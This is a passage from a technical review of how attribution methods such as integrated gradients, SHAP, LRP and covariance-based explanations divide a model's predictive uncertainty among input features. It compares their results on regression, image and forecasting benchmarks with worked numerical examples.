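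The entries add up to 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, as they should. The table compares the scores for the two features.

| Explanation of the variance | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG from zero | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley values, zero reference | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Covariance, marginal | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Covariance, diagonal | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Feature 2 lowers the uncertainty according to the first three explanations and raises it according to the diagonal. Both are valid because the effect of feature 2 depends on feature 1. In this example, the ensemble variance is (x₁ − x₂)². If x₁ is 2, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 brings the two predictions closer together, and the variance falls from 4 to 1. If x₁ is 0, the same change pulls the predictions apart, and the variance rises from 0 to 1. The diagonal scores measure each feature's effect when the other is zero, while IG, Shapley values and the marginal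 summary also include the interaction between the features.

For linear models without biases, the ensemble variance consists only of squares of features and products of two features. IG and Shapley values with a zero reference both divide each product equally between its two features, and so does the marginal summary, which is why the first three rows agree. The marginal summary can therefore differ from IG and Shapley values only when the networks are nonlinear or the reference is not zero.

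Plain LRP produces different scores again. To apply it to the variance, Bley and colleagues add a layer on top of the ensemble that squares each network's deviation from the average, and they treat the average as a constant. In the example, both squared deviations are 1, so LRP assigns each model half of the variance as relevance. If the squaring unit passes this relevance on unchanged, the first model's half goes to feature 1 and the second's to feature 2, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5). If the unit treats the average as a bias that absorbs part of the relevance, the scores are (2, −1).

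A serious weakness of the version that gives (0.5, 0.5) is that it can assign most of the variance to a feature the models agree on completely. Suppose a third feature adds 10 to both predictions, making them 14 and 12. The variance is still 1, but LRP assigns 0.77 of it to feature 3, because it divides each model's relevance in proportion to what the features contribute to that model's prediction, and feature 3 contributes most to both. IG, Shapley values and the covariance explanation all give feature 3 zero.

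### What the diagonal leaves out

The diagonal consists of variances, which can't be negative, so it can identify features that increase disagreement but never ones that reduce it. Its scores also don't add up to the ensemble variance. In the example, their sum is five times as large.

The gap is more extreme at the input (3, 3), where both models predict 6 and the ensemble variance is therefore zero. The diagonal still gives each feature a score of 9, because the models reach the same prediction in completely different ways. A user who saw only these scores might conclude that the ensemble was very uncertain.

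The diagonal also depends on how finely the input is divided into features. Suppose the scores for floor area have a variance of 4 across an ensemble, and we replace floor area with two identical copies that each contribute half as much. Each copy's scores have a variance of 1, so the diagonal assigns floor area a total of 2 instead of 4. The marginal summary adds the covariance of 1 between the copies to each copy's variance, which keeps the total at 4. Something similar could happen in images. If the networks disagree about a hat as a whole, and the hat covers thousands of pixels, most of that disagreement lies in the interactions between its pixels, which the diagonal drops.

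### A test on seven datasets

Despite these weaknesses, the diagonal did best in the experiments of Bley and colleagues. They used seven regression datasets, including California house prices, wine quality and French electricity prices. For each dataset, they trained an ensemble of ten networks with hidden layers of 900, 600 and 300 units. They then explained the ensemble variance for the 100 test inputs where it was highest, and used feature flipping to measure how fast it fell.

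They replaced removed features with values drawn to be plausible given the remaining features. IG's reference was the average training input, which is zero in the standardised data. They repeated the experiment with Monte Carlo dropout, using ten random versions of a single network. The table gives the average score over the seven datasets, where lower is better.

| Method | Ten networks | Monte Carlo dropout |
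|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, marginal | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| CovGI, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| IG | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient × input | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| CovGI, marginal | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Plain gradient | 0.482 | 0.510 |

With ten separate networks, CovLRP with the diagonal had or tied for the best score on six of the seven datasets. The exception was kin8nm, which simulates a robot arm, where Shapley value sampling scored 0.357 and CovLRP with the diagonal scored 0.375. Plain LRP scored 0.409, worse than IG's 0.384. Kin8nm has only eight features, which makes Shapley values easier to estimate, but this can't be the whole reason. California Housing also has eight, and CovLRP won clearly there, by 0.316 to 0.380. When dropout was used instead of separate networks, CovLRP won on kin8nm too.

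Whether IG or Shapley value sampling does better depends on how the ensemble was made. When it consisted of separate networks, Shapley sampling did better on all seven datasets, although only by 0.001 on wine quality. IG did better on five of the seven with dropout, so the reversal in the averages doesn't come from one unusual dataset. Someone who tested the two methods on a deep ensemble could easily choose the worse one for a dropout model.

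Much of CovLRP's lead comes from using LRP instead of a gradient method. With separate networks, going from gradient × input to LRP lowers the average score by 0.050, and adding the covariance, summarized by its diagonal, lowers it by another 0.019. With dropout, the two steps lower it by 0.034 and 0.044. Bley and colleagues built covariance explanations only on LRP and gradient × input, so the comparison doesn't show how well a diagonal built on IG would do.

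Plain LRP came third with separate networks, even though it can assign relevance to features on which all the networks agree. Perhaps those features often also make the prediction uncertain. Schiller and colleagues give the example of a house so large that it is an outlier in the training data. Its size dominates the predicted price and also makes the prediction uncertain, so explanations of the price and of the uncertainty would highlight much the same feature.

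The size of the differences is uncertain because each dataset had only one ensemble of each kind and the scores have no error bars. On wine quality, the diagonal and marginal versions of CovLRP scored 0.396 and 0.397, which is too close to tell which is better. The advantage over IG is more convincing because it appears on every dataset with both kinds of ensemble.

### Why the diagonal beats the marginal

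Bley and colleagues suggest two reasons why a summary improves when it leaves out the part of the variance that comes from interactions between features. Interactions are hard to assign to single features, and they depend more on the exact values of the features than the diagonal does. As the test replaces more features, the input moves away from the one being explained, so the information about interactions becomes unreliable.

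An example shows how this works. Let the ensemble variance be

s² = (x₁ + x₂)² + 2x₃²

and consider the input (2, 1, 1), where the variance is 11. The diagonal scores are (4, 1, 2). The product of x₁ and x₂ contributes another 4, which the marginal summary splits equally, so the marginal scores are (6, 3, 2). Both summaries rank feature 1 first, but the diagonal ranks feature 3 second and the marginal ranks feature 2 second.

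The test now replaces feature 1 with zero, which removes its interaction with feature 2 and lowers the variance from 11 to 3. Feature 2 now contributes only 1, but its marginal score of 3 still includes half of the lost interaction. Following the marginal ranking gives variances of 11, 3, 2 and 0, while the diagonal ranking gives 11, 3, 1 and 0. The diagonal ranking reduces the variance faster, even though the marginal scores fully accounted for the original variance.

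So part of the diagonal's advantage comes from the test, which computes the ranking once and reuses it as the input changes. If the test recomputed the marginal scores after each replacement, the marginal ranking would choose feature 3 second and do no worse than the diagonal. The diagonal's ranking may well be more useful to someone who wants to know which features to change to make a prediction more certain, but explaining how the features together produce the variance at this input requires the interactions.

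The results for gradient × input also suggest that the diagonal accounts for most of the benefit. For ReLU networks without biases, applying gradient × input directly to the ensemble variance gives exactly twice the marginal scores of CovGI, so both rank the features in the same order. The networks in the experiment probably had biases, but the two methods' averages still differ by at most 0.005. Keeping only the diagonal improves CovGI from 0.343 to 0.291.

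### Interactions during a storm

Bley and colleagues also give an example where the interactions were the most informative part. They trained ten networks to predict German electricity prices for each hour of the next day from past prices, renewable production and demand. When there are several outputs, the method explains the sum of their variances by summing the covariance matrices.

In February 2020, a storm caused extremely high wind power production, and the networks disagreed strongly. The diagonal of the matrix highlighted high renewable production, especially at night, and dips in demand. The matrix also showed a strong interaction around midnight between high production and low demand. This led the researchers to look at residual demand, the demand that other power plants have to supply after renewable production is subtracted. Over the whole month, the ensemble variance was high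 when residual demand was low. Separate scores for production and demand would have made this relationship harder to notice.

They had used the ensemble variance to measure price volatility, which is a property of the market. But the networks could also have disagreed because their training data, from 2019, contained few hours with so much wind and so little demand. In that case, the explanation would be correct about the networks but would be little evidence of how volatile prices are in such hours.

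Bley and colleagues also worried that LRP would give worse results because it assigns no relevance to a feature whose value is zero. They therefore replaced every value x with four inputs, 1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x, at least three of which are nonzero for any x. This supports the earlier suspicion that LRP missed causes of noise in the tables of Iversen and colleagues because average values were coded as zero. The remedy requires training the networks on the new inputs, so it can't fix explanations of an existing model.

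### Hats and eyeglasses

The storm had no known correct explanation. To get closer to one, Bley and colleagues withheld some photographs from training, so that they knew what the networks had not learned. They trained ensembles of five image networks to classify people as male or female in CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. In one experiment, they removed all training photographs with hats, and in another all those with eyeglasses. They then trained a copy of each ensemble further on the missing photographs.

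The extra training raised accuracy from 98% to 98.3% for hats and from 97.9% to 98.2% for eyeglasses. For each feature, the researchers chose the 100 test photographs with that feature for which the extra training had lowered the ensemble variance most. They applied CovLRP with the diagonal summary and added up the pixel scores within hand-drawn outlines of hats, glasses, hair and other parts.

Before the extra training, the missing feature was a main source of the explained uncertainty. Afterwards, its share fell substantially, and the feature accounted for most of the overall reduction in uncertainty. A developer could use such an explanation to decide which photographs to collect, though it would be much less useful for this if the uncertainty were aleatoric.

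This is good evidence that CovLRP can find an unfamiliar object, but the photographs were favourable cases. Choosing those with the largest fall in variance made it likely that the hat or the glasses had caused the disagreement. The experiment doesn't show how often CovLRP would find the cause in a randomly chosen uncertain photograph, or compare CovLRP with IG or SHAP, which might have highlighted the same objects.

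### When the explanation creates unfamiliar inputs

IG and SHAP run a model on artificial inputs that often look like nothing in the training data, so the output there may be arbitrary. When the output is epistemic uncertainty, the error is likely to be upward, because a good ensemble is supposed to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Replacing features can therefore create the uncertainty that the method then divides among them.

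For example, suppose the two linear models from before take a house's floor area and number of rooms as features, scaled so that the two are always equal in the training data. The models, with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), then make identical predictions for every training house. They disagree only about houses whose floor area doesn't match their number of rooms, and the variance of their predictions, (x₁ − x₂)², measures the mismatch.

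To explain the house (3, 3) with a reference of (0, 0), SHAP also uses the variance at (3, 0) and (0, 3). The models agree about the real house and the reference, but the variance at both artificial houses is 9. The effects cancel, and both features get a score of zero. But if the models disagree only about houses that are too large for their number of rooms, the variance is 9 at (3, 0) and 0 at (0, 3), and the Shapley values are 4.5 for floor area and −4.5 for rooms. SHAP then gives both features large scores, even though the models agree perfectly about the house. IG gives both features a score of zero in this second case, because its path from (0, 0) to (3, 3) passes only through houses whose size and rooms match.

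A blank reference for IG can also be unfamiliar to the models. If an ensemble's variance is 1 for a photograph and 4 for a black image, IG's scores for the photograph add up to −3. A neutral reference for a variance output causes the same problem.

CovLRP avoids part of the problem because it runs each network only on the real input. It still, in a sense, compares features with zero, as its diagonal scores of (9, 9) for the house (3, 3) show. A covariance explanation built on IG or SHAP would use artificial inputs again, but it would use them to explain each network's prediction rather than the variance.

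Unfamiliar inputs don't always increase the uncertainty, however. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Getting a CLUE* with two crescent-shaped groups of points. Epistemic uncertainty grows in all directions away from the data for a simple model with uncertain weights, but along only one of the two axes for a Bayesian neural network. They also changed an ambiguous handwritten digit in the direction that lowered the network's uncertainty fastest. The result looked like noise, but the network was more certain about it than about the original. Replacing features can therefore hide disagreement among models as well as create it.

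### How much evidence there is

A direct test would compare the ensemble variance at real inputs with the variance at the artificial inputs that SHAP and IG use. No such experiment appears to have been published, so the case for the problem rests on the argument above and on indirect evidence.

Some of this evidence concerns the confidence of single models. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, replaced features with averages, zeros or blurred pixels, as explanation methods do, and checked whether classifiers' probabilities still matched their accuracy. The probabilities often didn't match. Over ten tabular datasets, the mismatch tended to grow with the share of replaced features. The pattern was less regular for images, and the mismatch for ResNet50, a common network, was largest when only a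 small share of the image had been replaced.

They then corrected the probabilities with a separate adjustment for each level of replacement, which also improved the explanations. On an electricity price dataset, they removed the three features that Shapley values ranked highest and retrained the model. The loss rose by 33% with the corrected ranking and by 24% with the original one, so the correction helped find features that mattered more. This is fairly strong evidence that unreliable outputs on replaced inputs damage explanations of predictions. It doesn't show how much networks disagree on those inputs, since they can all be badly calibrated in the same way.

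*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* tests the use of a realistic image as the reference. For each handwritten digit, the method generates a similar digit that the classifier is almost certain about. When blurring affected only 1% of the image's information, blurring the pixels identified by IG with this reference removed 75% of the uncertainty, compared with 47% for ordinary IG. For SHAP, using this reference instead of random values from the data to fill in pixels raised the figure from 12% to 52%.

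These are large improvements, but the explained uncertainty was the entropy of a single classifier. The new reference is more realistic than the old one, but it is also much closer to the image being explained, so fewer pixels can receive a score. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

The nearest thing to evidence about ensembles themselves comes from feature flipping, which also replaces features. Schiller and colleagues applied covariance explanations to wine quality with Monte Carlo dropout and got scores between 1.12 and 1.22. If 1 stands for the original variance, replacing features made the networks disagree more on average. They attribute the high scores mainly to ensemble variances so small that minor changes look large, but also warn that replaced features can introduce new epistemic uncertainty. Networks that randomly drop connections instead of units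 scored between 0.89 and 0.95.

On wine quality with dropout, by contrast, Bley and colleagues measured a score of 0.489 for the diagonal version of CovLRP. The two studies used different networks and chose their inputs differently. Schiller's group used random test inputs, and Bley's group used the 100 with the highest variance. When an input's variance is extreme, changing almost any feature usually lowers it, even if the replacement adds some disagreement. The choice of inputs may therefore have hidden the problem in Bley's larger experiment.

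## What changes when uncertainty is an entropy or a prediction interval?

Uncertainty can be measured as a variance, but work on classifiers mostly uses entropy, and many regression models output a prediction interval. Switching between these measures changes the attribution even if the model, the input and the attribution method stay the same, and it can change which feature ranks highest.

### Variance, standard deviation and entropy

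A Gaussian distribution with variance σ² has the entropy

H = ½ log(2πe · σ²) = ½ log σ² + 1.42

Entropy and variance therefore always agree about which of two houses has the more uncertain price, but they can disagree about why.

In a simple example, a reference house has a variance of 1. Old age multiplies the variance by 4 and an unusual floor plan multiplies it by 9, so a house with both has a variance of 36. Age increases the variance by 3 if it is added first (from 1 to 4) and by 27 if it is added second (from 9 to 36), so its Shapley value is the average, 15. The floor plan increases the variance by 8 or 32, so its Shapley value is 20. Entropy depends on the logarithm of the variance, which turns multiplication into addition, so age adds ½ log 4 = 0.69 to the entropy in either order and the floor plan adds ½ log 9 = 1.10.

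| Explained measure | Age | Floor plan | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, from 1 to 36 | 15 | 20 | 43% and 57% |
| Standard deviation, from 1 to 6 | 2 | 3 | 40% and 60% |
| Entropy, from 1.42 to 3.21 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 39% and 61% |

The floor plan stays ahead on every scale, and with two features and a single reference house it has to. The difference between the two Shapley values is then

φ₁ − φ₂ = v({1}) − v({2})

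which compares the house that has only feature 1 with the house that has only feature 2. Taking logarithms changes the size of this difference but not its sign. With three features, the comparison also includes houses that have the third:

φ₁ − φ₂ = ½ [v({1}) − v({2})] + ½ [v({1,3}) − v({2,3})]

If the two brackets have opposite signs, a logarithm can change which is larger in magnitude. For example, suppose age adds 3 to a variance of 1, and an unusual floor plan and a slow market add 8, but only when they occur together. For a house with all three, the Shapley values of the variance are 3 for age and 4 for each of the other two features. For the entropy, they are 0.51 and 0.37. Age moves from last to first because the logarithm rises more when the variance goes from 1 to 4 than when it goes from 9 to 12.

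SHAP usually averages over many references, and then even two features can rank in a different order for entropy than for variance. Suppose half the houses in a district are old, which raises their variance from 1 to 9, and a very rare defect doubles a house's variance. An old house with the defect has a variance of 18, against an average of 5. The defect scores higher than age for variance (7 against 6) but lower for entropy (0.35 against 0.55).

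With a single reference, IG can reverse the ranking of two features when the output changes from variance to entropy. If one feature raises the variance from 1 to 4 early on the path, and the other raises it from 4 to 8 later, their variance scores are 3 and 4, but their entropy scores are 0.69 and 0.35. LRP is less sensitive to this change because a unit with a single input passes all its relevance to that input. Adding a logarithm or an exponential at the end of the network therefore changes the total relevance but not each feature's share of it.

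Such reversals also occur in practice, at least for predictions. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found that the important features ranked differently for a classifier's probability than for its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) works through a model whose log-odds are linear. A feature's score for the log-odds depends only on that feature's value, but its score for the probability depends on the values of all features.

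The right scale depends on the model. Entropy suits causes that multiply the noise, because their contributions no longer depend on the order in which they are considered, while variance suits independent causes that each add some noise. Entropy also has the advantage that IG and SHAP scores don't depend on the currency unit, whereas switching from euros to thousands of euros divides every variance score by a million.

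### Integrated gradients on a classifier's entropy

*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, by Perez, Skalski and colleagues, applies IG to the entropy of image classifiers. In a photograph from a dogs-and-cats dataset, IG attributed uncertainty to a leash and a human hand, which is plausible. But plain IG did poorly in most of their measurements, which they attribute to two known weaknesses of a black reference image. Black pixels get no score, even when the network is unsure because of a gap in the loop of a 9, and the images along the path from the reference to the input look like nothing in the training data.

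Their remedy is to start from a similar image that the classifier assigns to the same class as the input, but with near certainty. They find this reference with an autoencoder, as CLUE does. The entropy at this reference is close to zero, unlike at the maximum-entropy reference of Martino and Tschiatschek, so the scores add up to nearly all of the input's entropy.

The method also changes the path, moving in a straight line from the autoencoder's code for the confident image to its code for the input. It decodes each point on this line into an image, so a clear 4 turns into an ambiguous one through other plausible 4s, and it adds up the entropy's gradients along the way. Because the autoencoder doesn't rebuild the input perfectly, a short straight path covers the remaining distance.

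The table gives the share of the entropy that Perez's group removed by blurring the highest-scored pixels. The blurring could remove at most 5% of the information in images of digits and clothing, and 10% in images of faces. The face classifiers detect smiles and arched eyebrows.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Smiles | Eyebrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, plain reference | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
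| IG, black and white references | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| IG, confident reference | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| IG, confident reference and new path | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.32 | 0.22 | – | – |
| KernelSHAP, confident reference | 0.68 | 0.30 | – | – |
| CLUE | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

For small greyscale images, the reference accounts for all of the improvement, and the new path is no better than a straight line. The path matters more for faces, especially smiles. The autoencoder's details mattered little once its code was long enough. On digits, the result rose from 0.74 with four numbers per code to 0.87 with 32, and hardly changed with longer codes.

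KernelSHAP's low scores may be due more to sampling than to Shapley values. It used about 3,600 altered images to score 784 pixels, fewer than five per pixel. It also did much better in a second test, which starts from a fully blurred image and restores pixels in order, starting with those that should lower the entropy most. On clothing images, it scored 0.90 and plain IG scored 0.76, where 1 is best. The confident reference, which had helped KernelSHAP in the first test, lowered its score to 0.84 in the second.

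The blurring test is also lenient because it records the largest reduction in entropy reached at any point. A method's score doesn't fall if blurring the pixels it ranks next raises the entropy again.

Explanations that use a confident reference can be unstable for the most ambiguous inputs. If a classifier gives a digit a 51% chance of being a 4 and a 49% chance of being a 9, the reference is a clear 4, and the explanation concerns the strokes that make the digit look like a 9. If a tiny change reverses the two probabilities, the entropy stays almost the same, but the reference becomes a clear 9 and the explanation concerns the strokes that make the digit look like a 4.

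### Sending the entropy backwards

In *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023) wanted to explain uncertainty without training an autoencoder. They argue that ordinary gradient methods fail on uncertainty because uncertainty estimates are small, so their gradients tend to vanish and the attribution scores scatter across the image.

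The plain gradient of the entropy also gives every pixel a score of zero for a maximally uncertain image. A two-class network computes the log-odds z and turns it into a probability p. The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z · p(1 − p), which is zero when z = 0 and p = 0.5, where the entropy is highest. IG avoids this failure, as it does when an output levels off.

UA-Backprop divides the uncertainty in three steps. It first splits the entropy into one term, −p log p, for each class. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the second class receives the largest part of the total of 0.80. It then distributes each part among the raw class scores from which the network computed the probabilities, using coefficients that add up to 1. Finally, it uses an existing gradient method to map the pixels that contribute to each class score, and rescales each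 map so that its values are positive and add up to 1.

The pixel scores therefore add up to the total uncertainty, which is one of the goals Wang's group lists. But the rescaling would make the scores of any map add up this way, even a random one, so this isn't evidence of accuracy. Unlike IG and SHAP, the method also can't show that a pixel lowers the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues want only positive scores because they are looking for imperfections in the input.

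Wang and colleagues tested UA-Backprop on the epistemic uncertainty of deep ensembles, again by blurring the highest-scored pixels. Averaged over four image datasets and two limits on blurring, UA-Backprop removed 0.607 of the uncertainty. Blur IG, which follows a path of increasingly sharp images, removed 0.581 and ordinary IG 0.559. Wang and colleagues write that their method consistently beats IG, but IG did better on photographs of house numbers at both limits. Most of the gap in the averages comes from handwritten digits. On the other three datasets, the averages are 0.56 for UA-Backprop and 0.55 for IG.

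CLUE and IG also rank differently in the two blurring studies. On digits, CLUE removed 0.87 of the uncertainty and IG 0.73 in Wang's experiment, but IG did much better than CLUE in the earlier one. One study explained the total entropy of a single classifier and the other explained the disagreement within an ensemble, and they measured the amount of blurring differently. A ranking for one measure of uncertainty may therefore not hold for another.

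Neither study tested LRP. Wang's group considered it unsuitable because it redistributes the value of an output, while uncertainty is about how outputs vary. That objection is too strong for regression, where Iversen's group later applied LRP to a variance output and Bley's group built CovLRP. The objection is stronger for entropy because LRP's layer rules don't fit the softmax and entropy steps.

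### What it means for SHAP to know a feature

SHAP scores for entropy, like those for variance, depend on the value function. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues), which introduced InfoSHAP, compares several value functions. An example with one feature shows how much they differ.

Let price equal floor area plus noise, in suitable units. Floor area has a mean of 0 and a variance of 3, and the noise has a variance of 1. When the floor area is unknown, the price has a variance of 4. Floor area is the only feature, so its score equals the total.

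| Value function, given the known features | Total that the scores explain | Score at area 0 | Score at area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the full prediction | Distance between the full prediction and the overall price distribution | 0.32 | 1.44 |
| Entropy of the price | Entropy of this prediction minus entropy of all prices | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Average entropy of the full predictions | Entropy of this prediction minus the average over houses | 0 | 0 |

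The first value function uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It gives larger scores to features that make the prediction unusual, so it mixes the mean with the uncertainty. The second measures how much knowing the floor area reduces uncertainty about the price. Such a score can also be positive. In one of Watson and colleagues' examples, learning a feature lowers an event's probability from 70% to 50%, which raises the entropy from 0.61 to 0.69.

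The third value function shows only whether this house's noise is unusual. Watson's group uses it in all its experiments, partly because it needs an uncertainty estimate only for complete inputs, while the other two need a separate price distribution for every set of known features.

In one regression experiment, InfoSHAP explained a second model trained to predict the logarithm of the first model's squared errors. Of the ten features in the data, five affected only the mean and five only the variance. The scores of the variance features clustered around zero in the first model, as did those of the mean features in the second.

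The logarithm puts these scores on the entropy scale. If the noise is Gaussian and the first model predicts the mean exactly, the best prediction of the log squared error is log σ² − 1.27. The constant cancels in SHAP, so the scores are exactly twice those for the entropy. If Iversen's group kept the logarithm, the scale could therefore explain part of the difference they found between InfoSHAP and SHAP on a variance output.

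Shapley values have a clear advantage over simpler rules when either of two features would remove the same uncertainty. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) scores ambiguous phrases by how much clarifying them reduces the entropy of a language model's answers. In a question about a man in a suit who walks into a bank, both "man in a suit" and "bank" are ambiguous, but learning that the man is a robber also rules out a riverbank. Suppose clarifying either phrase lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0. A leave-one-out score gives both phrases zero, because it measures how much clarifying one phrase reduces the entropy after the other has been clarified, while Shapley values split the reduction equally and give each phrase about 0.35.

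To test this, Lee and colleagues used the total score to tell ambiguous inputs from clear ones. On ambiguous sentence pairs, a random ambiguous input had a higher total than a random clear one in 78% of cases with Shapley values and 49% with leave-one-out (guessing gives 50%). But any scores that add up to the full reduction in entropy would give the same total, so this result is little evidence that the right phrase got the score. Using only the highest-scored phrase gave 78% and 53%, which is somewhat better evidence.

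### The width of a prediction interval

Conformal prediction turns almost any regression model into one that outputs intervals. It measures the model's errors on held-out calibration data and finds the size that, say, 90% of them don't exceed. The interval is the prediction plus or minus that amount. In this standard version, every interval has the same width, so IG or ordinary SHAP applied to the width gives every feature a score of zero.

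*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) gets a different answer because it trains a new model for every set of features. Say the interval is 200,000 euros wide with no features, 120,000 with floor area, 180,000 with age and 90,000 with both. Floor area then gets a score of −85,000 euros and age −25,000. The scores measure how much each feature narrows intervals in general, and they are the same for every house.

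Two other versions adapt the width to the input. One multiplies the calibration error by a predicted spread, so for a fixed model, explaining the width is the same as explaining that spread. If the spread is a standard deviation, the 40% and 60% in the first table apply. The other predicts the interval's two ends directly and then adjusts them.

Il Idrissi's group tested both on data in which five features affect only the mean and five others only the variance. The scores for the width fell between those for the mean and those for the variance. The group takes this as a sign that intervals contain information beyond the mean and variance. Retraining is a simpler explanation. A model without floor area can't account for the price differences that floor area causes, so its intervals get wider, even if floor area has no effect on the noise.

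Retraining takes a lot of compute. Twelve features require 4,096 models, so for larger datasets they train only the models needed for a random sample of feature orders.

They also tried the proportional Shapley value, which gives a larger share of each interaction to features that contribute more on their own. In the example with a variance of 36, age alone adds 3, the floor plan alone adds 8, and their interaction adds the remaining 24. Splitting the 24 equally gives age 15 and the floor plan 20, as usual, while splitting it in the ratio 3 to 8 gives them 9.5 and 25.5. For the entropy, both rules give 0.69 and 1.10 because there is no interaction to split. On a dataset of Facebook posts, the choice of rule could change the ranking of features for the interval's upper end.

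Part of a prediction interval's width comes from the calibration data rather than the input. RC Trust (2026), a research centre at TU Dortmund, describes a fairly new used car whose price interval was about 4,855 dollars wide. Giving less weight to old, high-mileage cars in the calibration data narrowed it to about 4,545 dollars, but the narrower interval no longer has the original guarantee of containing the right share of prices. Scores for the car's own features would not show this effect of the calibration data.

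### Forecasts with several outputs

A forecast for several hours has a variance for each hour and correlations between hours. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, point out that explaining each hour separately misses the correlations.

If a feature raises the correlation between two hourly prices from 0 to 0.92 while each variance stays at 1, neither hour's entropy changes, so the feature gets a score of zero for both. But the joint entropy falls by 0.94, because it contains the term ½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. Adding up the variances, as Bley's group did for its hourly electricity prices, would also miss this change.

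Koenen and colleagues compute Shapley values for three kinds of entropy: the entropy of each output alone (separate), of each output given the earlier ones (conditional), and of all outputs together (joint). A feature's conditional scores add up to its joint score. The sum of its separate scores minus its joint score measures its effect on the dependence between outputs. In a synthetic forecast with four outputs, a feature that controlled only the correlation between them had separate scores of exactly zero but the largest negative conditional score.

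A feature can lower joint entropy and still make a total harder to predict. In the two-hour example, the variance of the total over both hours rises from 2 to 3.84 because the errors no longer cancel out. Someone planning for total demand would therefore call the feature a source of uncertainty.

The method also needs a good estimate of the joint entropy. Koenen's group compared DeepAR, a forecasting network, with Chronos, a general-purpose forecasting model, on electricity data. Dependence accounted for a larger part of the scores for Chronos than for DeepAR, but two ways of estimating Chronos's entropy gave substantially different results.

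### Checks against exact values

When there are few features, researchers can compute exact Shapley values and measure how close approximations come to them. Watson's group did this with four correlated features and a variance equal to the exponential of their weighted sum, which makes the entropy linear in the features. With most methods of filling in unknown features, the estimates approached the exact values as the sample grew. Methods that accounted for the correlations tended to be more accurate than those that ignored them.

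*EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between explaining a prediction and explaining its uncertainty. The researchers trained agents to play tic-tac-toe against a random opponent and used the squares on the board to explain three outputs: the expected result of a move, the variance caused by hiding squares from the agent, and the variance caused by the opponent's random play. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and exact Shapley values.

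| Agent | Expected result | Variance from hidden squares | Variance from the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for hidden squares | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Agent trained with hidden squares | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| EXPOSURE | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The first two agents explained the expected result almost as well as EXPOSURE did, but were clearly worse at explaining both variances. They compute the variance caused by hidden squares as the average squared result minus the square of the average result. This subtraction magnifies small errors. If the two terms are 0.82 and 0.81, the variance is 0.01, and an error of 1% in the first term changes it by about 80%. EXPOSURE instead fills in the hidden squares many times and measures how much the agent's estimates vary.

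Variances can be easier to explain than expected results. Against a stronger opponent that made occasional random moves, the agent trained with hidden squares reached 0.65 for the variance from the opponent, 0.42 for the expected result and 0.23 for the variance from hidden squares. Farhadyar and colleagues compared each agent's scores with exact values computed from that agent's own outputs, so these figures measure how well a method approximates Shapley values, not whether the agent estimated its uncertainty correctly.

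## Can tests tell which uncertainty attribution is right?

Researchers can compare an attribution with exact Shapley values only in small problems, and with the true causes of noise only in data they made themselves, so users with real datasets have to rely on indirect tests. In March 2026, Schiller and colleagues applied eight of these tests to covariance explanations, which score a feature by how much its attribution varies across an ensemble. SHAP did much worse than LRP and IG on most of the tests, probably because of random sampling rather than Shapley values themselves. LRP and IG got almost the same results on a table of wine data, but their results on images differed clearly in some of the tests.

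### The design and the eight metrics

The study uses a network with two hidden layers of 50 units to predict a wine's rating from 11 features in the Wine Quality dataset, and a small convolutional network to classify handwritten digits in MNIST. Each ensemble consists of random versions of one network, made with Monte Carlo dropout or with dropconnect, which switches off connections instead of units. The researchers used dropconnect only in the last layer to save computing time. They trained and tested on five splits of each dataset and explained 100 random test inputs per split.

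For each version of the network, they attributed the prediction with LRP, IG, Shapley value sampling, gradient × input or LIME. The uncertainty scores are the diagonal of the covariance matrix. On MNIST, they used GradientSHAP instead of Shapley value sampling and left out LIME because it required too much computation.

Two of the metrics measure repeatability by comparing runs of the same attribution with different random seeds. One is cosine similarity, which uses the sizes of the scores, and the other is rank correlation, which uses only their order.

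Complexity measures how widely the scores are spread over the features. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total, complexity is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is 0 if one feature has the whole score and ln 11 = 2.398 if all 11 wine features have equal scores. Schiller and colleagues consider low complexity good because short explanations are easier to understand.

Relative input stability divides the relative change in the attribution scores by the relative change in the input. It takes the highest ratio over up to 50 slightly altered copies of the input, counting only those whose predicted variance is within 0.05 of the original's. Lower values are better. The fifth metric is feature flipping.

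The remaining three measure what Schiller and colleagues call conveyance, meaning whether added uncertainty reaches the right feature's score. For relative rank improvement, they move one wine feature to four standard deviations above its mean, which should make the network less certain, and compare the feature's rank before and after:

(old rank − new rank) / old rank

A feature that moves from fourth to first gets 0.75, and one that drops from second to fifth gets −1.5.

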